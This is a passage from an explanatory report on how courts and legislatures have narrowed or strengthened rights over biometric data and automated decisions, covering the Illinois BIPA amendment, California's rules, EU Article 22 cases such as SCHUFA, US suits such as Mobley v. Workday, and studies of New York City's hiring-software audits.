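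In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a claim by Latrina Cothron, who managed a hamburger restaurant where employees scanned their fingers to open their pay records and computers. Her complaint said that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, a decade after the act took effect. White Castle argued that her claim arose with the first scan in 2008 and that she had sued too late. By four votes to three, the court rejected this defence and held that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission to an outside company.

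The three dissenting judges reasoned that a person loses control of her fingerprint only once, because later scans give the company nothing new. The majority relied on the wording of the act and reasoned that if only the first scan counted as a violation, a company that had already broken the law would have little reason to stop. White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion. The majority answered that judges could award less and that it found no sign that legislators meant to destroy businesses. It invited the legislature to clarify the law.

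Plaintiffs' lawyers quickly filed more suits. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023) counted 74 new suits in Illinois circuit courts in the two months before the decision and 122 in the two months after.

### One employee and 2,400 scans

In August 2024 Illinois amended the act for the first time. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that now counts as a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies if the company repeatedly sends the data to the same recipient. The amendment also lets people consent with an electronic signature.

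Suppose a warehouse worker scans her finger at the start and end of each shift, 240 days a year, and her employer never obtained a release. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court set a five-year limit for bringing claims. Over five years, she scans her finger 2 × 240 × 5 = 2,400 times. The table gives the most she could claim for collection alone.

| | Before the amendment | After |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, negligent violation ($1,000) | $2.4 million | $1,000 |
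| One worker, reckless violation ($5,000) | $12 million | $5,000 |
| 100 such workers, negligent violation | $240 million | $100,000 |

The amendment also gives employers less reason to correct a mistake quickly. Under *Cothron*, each working day after the first unlawful scan added at least $2,000 to this worker's possible claim. Now another day adds nothing to the employer's liability unless the employer hires someone new or its continued neglect turns a negligent violation into a reckless one.

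Companies paid far less than the old maximum. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 for each of 9,500 workers. In the first jury trial, the railway company BNSF lost a verdict of $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 drivers. The judge set aside the award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF later settled for $75 million. Facebook paid $650 million over a feature that suggested names for faces in photographs. Settlements under the act over the decade to early 2024 totaled more than $1 billion, according to Duane Morris (2024). The amendment brought the law closer to actual settlements, but it also removed the threat that had pushed defendants to settle.

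### The cases already in court

Legislators did not specify whether the limit covered lawsuits filed before August 2024. Most federal trial judges who considered the question ruled that it did not. One first ruled for the employer and then reversed herself, as WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026) recounts.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, overruled them in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at railway sites. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) calculates that he could have claimed $7.5 million, at $5,000 per scan. He can now recover $5,000 for all of them.

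Under Illinois law, if an amendment does not specify its timing, changes to people's rights and duties apply only to the future, but changes to procedure can apply to pending cases. Illinois courts treat remedies as procedure. The judges classed this amendment as a change of remedy because legislators had edited the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties alone. The plaintiffs objected that a smaller penalty alters how companies behave, but the court replied that every change of remedy does so to some degree. The plaintiffs also had no protected claim to the larger sum, since the act provides only that a winner "may" recover damages.

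On this reasoning, a legislature can reduce the penalty for past as well as future conduct, provided it leaves the duties unchanged. People who rely on a private right of action therefore risk having their remedy reduced after a violation has occurred. The U.S. Chamber (2026), the country's largest business lobby, filed a brief in *Clay* asking for this result, and other business groups had supported White Castle in 2023.

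The question remains open in Illinois courts, because the Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule and Illinois judges may disagree. The ruling could also send cases back to state court, since federal courts generally hear class actions of this kind only if more than $5 million is at stake. A class of 900 workers claiming $5,000 each would seek only $4.5 million, but it would easily have passed the threshold if every scan counted separately.

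### Whether Illinois cut the right because it worked

The timing suggests that lawsuits led Illinois to narrow its Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act stayed unchanged for 16 years, and for about half of that time almost nobody sued under it. Legislators introduced bills to narrow it from 2016, after users had sued Facebook, but none passed until the Illinois Supreme Court had cited a $17 billion estimate of damages.

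The act also changed how companies behaved. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, the year a judge approved its settlement, and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and uncertainty about regulation, so the lawsuits may not have been its only reason. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photographs on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. Sony declined to sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois.

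But legislators cut the multiplier that four judges had found in the text, and left the duties and the right to sue in place. Filings then fell to 150, about 65% below the 2024 figure and well below the 362 of 2022. This suggests that the amendment did more than restore the law as most defendants had understood it before 2023. Privacy World's *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025) gives a looser count of at least 100 class actions, also far below earlier years.

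The amendment probably caused only part of that fall. Federal filings had already dropped to 13 in the first quarter of 2024, from a quarterly average of 22 in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal BIPA Complaints in Q1 Drop to Four-Year Low* (2024). A lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *BIPA Litigation May Subside but Don't Sleep on Compliance* (2025) expected fewer suits as more companies complied. If companies now ask for consent, fewer lawsuits are a sign of success, but filings alone don't show how many companies do.

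Deterrence now depends on how many people a company scans. A restaurant with ten employees could still owe $10,000 plus legal fees, far more than ten consent forms would cost, but few lawyers will look for such a case. The threat to large companies remains enormous. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against a class action over face grouping in its Photos app. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that as many as 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each, or $32.5 billion. Even at $1,000 each, the total would be $6.5 billion. Apple says it cannot access the data and does not know who appears in users' albums. Sidley Austin's *Biometric Litigation Risks Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment* (2024) had predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would turn to larger classes.

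Duffy and colleagues point out that the limit also does not expressly cover failing to publish a deletion policy, failing to protect the data or profiting from it. Bilyk (2026) reports in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* that the truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific is also going ahead.

Texas passed a similar biometric law in 2001, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The first lawsuit under the law came in 2022, when the state sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. A public enforcer can therefore win more in one case than thousands of plaintiffs do, though Texas took two decades to bring its first case.

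### California narrowed its rights before they began

California's rights over automated decisions come from a 2020 ballot measure, in which voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency and told it to write rules on people's rights to learn about automated decisions and to opt out of them. Legislators can amend the law only in ways that further its privacy purposes. This limit protects the instruction to write rules, but the agency decides what the rules contain.

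The agency's package included both kinds of obligation. Companies would have to assess the risks before certain uses of personal data, and larger ones would need yearly cybersecurity audits. The agency opened formal rulemaking in November 2024, revised the text in May 2025 and adopted it in July. The state office that reviews regulations approved it in September.

| | Draft of November 2024 | Final text of 2025 |
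|---|---|---|
| Software covered by the rights | Replaces a human decision or supplies a key factor in it | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision |
| Uses covered by the rights | Significant decisions, extensive profiling (including for advertising) and training of some AI systems | Significant decisions only |
| Fields that count as significant | Include insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Lending, housing, education, work and health care |
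| Start of the rights | When the rules take effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Risk assessments | Company must not proceed if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits | Avoiding such processing is the stated goal |
| Deadline to assess existing uses | 24 months after the rules take effect | 31 December 2027 |
| First cybersecurity audits | 24 months after the rules take effect | April 2028, 2029 or 2030, with the largest companies first |

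The new definition of the software narrowed the rights most. The draft gave an applicant rights if a recruiter relied on the software's score as a key factor. The final text gives her none if the recruiter understands the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. If no recruiter does all three, she is entitled to notice, can ask how the software reached its decision and can opt out. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or if its hiring software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The draft required an evaluation of the software for the second exception, but the final text does not. Only the agency and the attorney general can enforce these rules, so she cannot sue over a wrongful refusal.

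The agency's first-year cost estimate for the automated-decision rules fell from $834 million to $143 million, or 83%, and staff expected the revised rules to exclude about 90% of the businesses covered by the draft. The first-year estimate for the whole package fell by about 64%, from roughly $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion, which implies a drop of about 60% for the rest of the package, mostly audits and assessments. Part of that drop comes from postponing audits to later years, whereas people excluded by the new definition gain no rights later. The compliance duties were therefore delayed and somewhat weakened, while the individual rights lost most of their scope.

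The reverse happened in Colorado, where legislators deleted the main duties and edited the rights. The cost of handling requests may explain the difference. The California draft would have let people opt out of profiling for advertising, and millions might have done so. When Apple began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether apps could track them, most refused. Business groups cited the agency's cost estimates as proof that the draft went too far, and some legislators accused the agency of exceeding its powers. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 to urge restraint, a week before the board agreed to the main cuts.

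### What set off each cut

Heavy use of the right explains why Illinois narrowed it, and perhaps why California did, since companies there could foresee such use. It does not explain the change in Britain, where a government seeking growth loosened a rule that had not cost businesses a comparable amount. Legislatures can thus narrow a right because it costs companies too much or because it has too few users to defend it.

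Britain, Illinois and California each kept their right in a narrower form. British applicants can still challenge a decision, but the general prohibition no longer protects them. Californians keep a right to notice, an explanation and a qualified opt-out, but only where software decides more or less alone. Illinois workers can still refuse a scan and sue without proving harm, but they can recover only one payment per violation instead of thousands.

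Illinois made the largest cut in monetary terms and still has the most enforcement. Plaintiffs filed 150 suits there in 2025, after the amendment, while Colorado's attorney general has brought no case under either of that state's AI acts. An Illinois employer that skips a consent form still risks a suit from any of its workers, whose lawyers can recover their fees. Those lawyers are also an organised group with a financial interest in keeping the right to sue, and neither the British nor the Californian right has a comparable group behind it.

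## Automated-decision rights in court

Legislators in Britain, Illinois and California weakened rights by rewriting them. Judges can also strengthen or weaken a right without changing the statute, and in Europe they have recently strengthened the rule on automated decisions. Courts made little use of that rule for decades, but since 2023 they have held that it can cover credit scores and that a token human check does not exempt a company from it. The United States has no general rule like this, so people there have turned to older rights, such as due process and protection from job discrimination.

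### From a French statute to Article 22

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, SAFARI, to link files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Its Article 2 barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of her personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 let people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

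The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the "sole basis" rule to every member state, but left each country to write its own law. Under Britain's 1998 act, a company could make decisions about a person by software alone unless she had demanded in writing that it not do so. In 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR replaced these national versions.

Courts rarely applied the rule. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, considered it in 2014, after a woman who had trouble financing a car asked how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated her score. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her which data it used but could keep the formula and the weights secret. It also reasoned that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice had its first chance to interpret Article 22 only in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is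 to Decide* (2023). That was 28 years after the directive. There may have been few cases because companies kept people involved in decisions, or because rejected applicants did not know about the software or the right.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA sells companies a score that predicts whether a person will pay. It sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

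In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks turned down almost every consumer whose score was too low.

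The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as EDRi does, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects. The reasoning seems to apply to hiring software too. If an employer relies heavily on a vendor's score, the vendor may have made an automated decision about the applicant.

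OQ did not get a loan or any money from this ruling. The Court of Justice answers questions of law, so the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which also had to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

The ruling also left borrowers to prove that their score was decisive. SCHUFA welcomed it and said its customers found scores important but "generally not the only decisive factor", as quoted in Aussiedlerbote's *Court restricts influence of Schufa score*. A rejected borrower cannot see how the bank decided, which makes it hard to show otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed over how much a borrower had to show. In 2025 a trial court in Bamberg inferred from the commercial use of the score and from banks' letters that the score was decisive. It awarded €1,000 and barred SCHUFA from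 producing the claimant's score by exclusively automated means. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, found that SCHUFA had not rebutted this, and awarded €3,000.

Appeal courts were stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order from the higher regional court in Nuremberg, holds that the mere possibility that a score influenced a lender is not enough. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) is narrower still, requiring an automated decision that takes effect directly, with no third party exercising its own judgement in between. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling, which concerned a score that a bank had used.

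Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased the burden of proof for consumers on 21 October 2026. Courts are to presume that a SCHUFA score caused a company's refusal of a contract if the company refused immediately after receiving the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to inferring lightning from thunder. If a phone company requests a customer's score at 10:00 and rejects her order at 10:05, she no longer needs the company's internal records to show that the score caused the rejection. SCHUFA would have to show another reason, such as a failed identity check. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

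A company can also argue that one of its employees made the decision. Uber made this argument in Amsterdam after its systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of the four. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court regarded the human review as little more than symbolic. It put the burden of proof on Uber, the party that held the evidence, whereas German appeal courts put it on borrowers.

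Companies can respond by changing how they use a score. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to show that they assessed the whole application and gave the score only a supporting role, and suggests documenting human involvement. A bank that follows this advice gives its customers much of what the article is meant to secure. But a bank could also write the documents without changing how it makes decisions, as Edelman found American employers doing after the civil rights laws, and a judge may find it hard to tell the difference.

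### Explanations and trade secrets

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the rating. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the GDPR. The judgment was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected CK's request to enforce it. The city considered the agency's explanation sufficient, although the agency had added nothing to it since the judgment.

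CK sued again. The Vienna court found signs that what the agency had told her was untrue. The agency's information showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal showed someone who could not afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison.

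In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. The Court reasoned that people cannot contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A lender might say, for example, that she would have passed the credit check with two fewer credit card applications in the past year.

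The Court did not accept secrecy as a complete defence. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake therefore conflicted with the GDPR. CK had won a useful definition, but more than five years after her final judgment she still had not received the explanation.

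The Wiesbaden court ruled on OQ's case in November 2025, seven years after she complained to the Hesse commissioner. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must explain why her data produced a score of 85.96%, rank the factors by their influence and describe how changes in her data would change the score.

The October 2026 rulings limit this right for other people. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, SCHUFA had sent the four claimants tables of their scores, ratings and types of data, but they wanted to know how the method worked. An appeal court in Dresden had largely agreed with them. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments and sent the cases back, so SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. But the judges held that if a score decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how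 it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings. SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret.

People whom no company has turned down can no longer expect that much, so someone who wants to check the reasoning before she applies for a mortgage has to risk a rejection first. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to know into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Article 15 of the GDPR requires meaningful information "at least" in cases of automated decisions, so the judges could have read it more broadly. They also doubted that the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the agency calculated only for consumers. According to the trade association BIIA, businesses saw a different number.

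In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. The Uber drivers had asked how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The Ola drivers had asked about a fraud probability score, among other things. The court was not persuaded that trade secrets justified withholding the information.

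In the United States, the closest equivalent to a right to an explanation is the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies but not private companies. Houston's school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could end a teacher's contract over a low score. Neither the district nor the teachers could see how SAS calculated the scores. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores. The district would not correct an error in one teacher's score, because recalculating it could change every other teacher's score.

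In May 2017 a federal judge held that a jury could find a due process violation because teachers had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. The judge rejected the union's other claims and reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, since the remedy was for the district to stop basing dismissals on them. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and paid $237,000 in legal fees. The district had let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016.

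In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence even though the company behind COMPAS, a program that rated his risk of reoffending, would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the sentencing judge mentioned the rating before imposing six years in prison. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the program, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

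The Wisconsin judges required future reports to carry written warnings, including one that some studies question whether such tools overrate the risk posed by minority offenders. Loomis had asserted an individual right, and the court responded with a procedure for officials. The warnings include no guidance on how much to discount a score. The Houston teachers did better partly because their district let the software's result largely determine the decision. Cases in Europe similarly depend on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

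### Who may sue, and whom

People can have trouble suing before a system has harmed them, or when they cannot tell whether it has. One way round this is to let organisations sue in the general interest, as Dutch law does. A group of civil rights organisations, joined by the trade union federation FNV, used this right to take the Dutch state to court over its System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI combined data from public agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. People did not learn that it had flagged them unless they asked or an investigation followed.

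On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor the factors it used, so nobody could check whether the system discriminated. The court left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under the GDPR. The ruling ended the scheme for everybody, which no individual request for human review could have done.

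A different question in the United States is whether job applicants can sue the company that made the hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in February 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied that its customers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions.

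In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated a traditional employer task to it. She feared that treating software differently from human decision-makers would gut anti-discrimination law. The Court of Justice had rejected an argument like Workday's from SCHUFA for much the same reason. Mobley claims that the software's results disadvantage protected groups, whether or not anyone intended this, so he did not have to prove that it decided alone and does not face the "solely automated" test that is an obstacle for European claimants.

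In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or over who choose to join. Workday had told her that its software processed about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and a defendant can ask a judge to break up such a group after both sides have gathered evidence. As of late 2026, the case is important because of whom it allows applicants to sue, but it has produced no finding of discrimination.

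A lawsuit filed in January 2026 relies on a still older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers companies that compile reports on people for purposes such as lending and hiring. Before an employer rejects someone over such a report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. They can then dispute errors. Two California job applicants argue that Eightfold, which scores candidates for employers, produces such reports without following the Act's rules. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the applicants are right, people would learn about a score before an employer rejected them over it, which Article 22 does not guarantee. Anyone who proves a wilful breach can recover $100 to $1,000 without showing a loss.

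The applicants sued in a California state court, where *TransUnion*'s limit on suits over a mere risk of harm does not apply. Their private right of action also let them sue without regulators' support. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the 1970 act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew the advice in May 2025. Mobley's lawsuit could also go on without agency support. The federal employment commission supported his case in 2024, but a presidential order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to claims about unintended discrimination.

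### Who pays for the case

A claim over a €10 phone contract is worth too little to cover years of litigation. The German awards of €1,000 and €3,000 are also small, and in Germany the loser generally pays the winner's statutory legal fees. A borrower who fails to prove that the bank relied on her score can therefore lose money by suing. The four claimants against SCHUFA also had to ask the courts to make the agency refund their legal costs from before the lawsuit, and the Dresden court must now decide that question again.

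Organisations paid much of the cost in the cases people won. A union backed the Houston teachers, a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the Uber and Ola claims, and most of the SyRI claimants were organisations. Public authorities helped in Austria, where CK started with a free complaint to the regulator.

Larger losses attract lawyers even without fixed damages. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed some 22,000 cases that the software had handled alone and found that 93% were wrong. The agency had taken people's wages and tax refunds, so they had money worth suing to recover. They sued in 2015, the state's Supreme Court let them seek damages in 2022, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. A right to an explanation gives people no such sum to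 recover, which helps explain why there have been so many more biometric suits in Illinois, where the law sets fixed damages for each person, than suits over explanations.

### What happened after the victories

Reported cases are a selected sample, because campaign groups choose claimants with strong facts and companies can settle the claims they expect to lose. Disputes that end when a company explains its decision after the first letter are not reported at all. The table therefore shows what a successful claim can achieve, but not how the average claim ends.

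| Case | What the winner obtained | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | A ruling that a score can be a decision, then an order to explain it | SCHUFA introduced a new score, and Germany passed a new scoring law |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | A definition of the explanation a company owes | The case returned to Vienna; the company had added nothing after losing in 2019 |
| Uber and Ola | Data and explanations for drivers | A court imposed penalties on Uber for incomplete compliance |
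| SyRI | An end to the scheme | The state did not appeal, but parliament later passed another data-sharing law |
| Houston | No dismissals over scores that teachers cannot verify | The district had already dropped the software |

The case against Uber shows why a judgment may need enforcing. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not properly explained the deactivations and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties. That is a small amount for Uber, about 1/1,400 of the €825 million fine that Rijo links to Article 22. Drivers brought the abuse to light, but a regulator can impose much larger penalties for it.

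The same claim might fail if a few words of Article 22 were changed. For a European Trade Union Institute study, researchers applied the Digital Omnibus proposal to four past workplace cases. Turki reports that they concluded the proposal's rewrite of Article 22 would have let Uber argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. EU governments appeared to drop the rewrite.

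The Dutch government did not appeal the SyRI judgment. In 2024 parliament gave final approval to a law that lets partnerships of public authorities pool data to fight crime and fraud. Critics call it "Super SyRI". After a court strikes down one scheme, officials can introduce another with a firmer basis in statute, and opponents then have to bring a new challenge.

SCHUFA has simplified its scoring. Blasek (2025) counts six earlier scores for different industries, drawn from more than 250 criteria. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that the new score uses twelve criteria and that consumers can calculate it themselves. Consumers and businesses will also see the same number. A simpler score is easier to explain, which helps SCHUFA comply with the judgments, but SCHUFA also has commercial reasons to win consumers' trust, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. The redesign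 does not take the score outside Article 22, since software still calculates it and a bank can still rely on it.

The German legislature did more to change the legal position. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, gives scoring its own legal basis. PayTechLaw describes the draft as a statutory exemption under Article 22, which allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the Lobbyregister (2026), the German parliament's register of lobbyists, one company welcomes the section as a secure legal framework. Consumers also gain. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, expects the section to make the transparency requirements more specific. People can still demand human review when a score is decisive.

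The Court of Justice has warned that a law like section 37a must satisfy the GDPR's general principles and cannot settle in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's. If section 37a survives that test, its effect will be similar to that of Britain's reform. SCHUFA will be able to score people automatically as long as it meets the conditions, and people turned down by a bank will still have to ask before anyone looks at their case.

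## Field studies and experiments on audits and human review

Reported lawsuits leave out employers whom nobody sues and applicants who never ask why software rejected them. To study these ordinary cases, researchers have searched company websites for audits and sent companies requests for personal data. Others have run experiments that change how auditors are paid, or that give people faulty software advice to see whether they notice.

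### How New York employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced most of the field evidence on AI audits. The city postponed enforcement twice, the second time from 15 April to 5 July 2023, according to Crowell's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law* (2023). An employer must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses software to assess them. The notice must explain how to request a different assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled candidate.

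New York City's AI hiring law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as an employer relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

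Suppose two banks license the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest evenly between experience and a written test, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and doesn't need one, though a low score there can lead to rejection almost as easily. Each bank sets its own weights and judges for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see the weights or challenge that judgement.

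### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how many employers' audit reports and notices to candidates an ordinary job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

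The study doesn't establish that the 95% of employers without a visible audit report broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students missed. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because a researcher can count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate how many are breaking the law.

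The employers' replies show how much depends on their own reading of the law. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, a change that would not appear in a count of audits. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

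Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit result. The law sets no pass mark, and the city's guidance says that employers need not act on an audit's findings, but a bad result could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination claim. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* says that a change to the state's human rights law highlights the risk of using a tool that the employer's own data show to disadvantage a protected group. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. A lawyer could reasonably advise a large company that breaking the audit law is the smaller risk. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

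### What the published audits measure

The audits that did appear contain impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

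Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every such document they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In the smaller Cornell collection, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios, so an audit with twenty ratios is included in the first figure even if only one is low.

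A reassuring ratio may also mean little. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift the results. If software selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* further applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

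At the lower limit, all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the software rejected them all. At the upper limit, they all belong to the group and the software selected them all. Suppose software advanced 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9, while 40 more applicants left the race question blank. The Black selection rate could then be anywhere from 45/140, or 32%, to 85/140, or 61%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21.

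On this worst-case calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues say the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Other weaknesses come from the city's rules. For software that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 52% of men and 48% of women score above the median, the ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, and that group includes 7% of the men and 3% of the women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43. Employers may also pool their data with those of others using the same product, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Where there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. In at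 least one case the "scores" came from a random number generator, so they can't show how the software treats people.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, a standard format and a rule against overwriting old reports. They lost one report because its owner took it down before they had saved a copy. The law requires an audit every year, but they could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software.

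### The state checks the city

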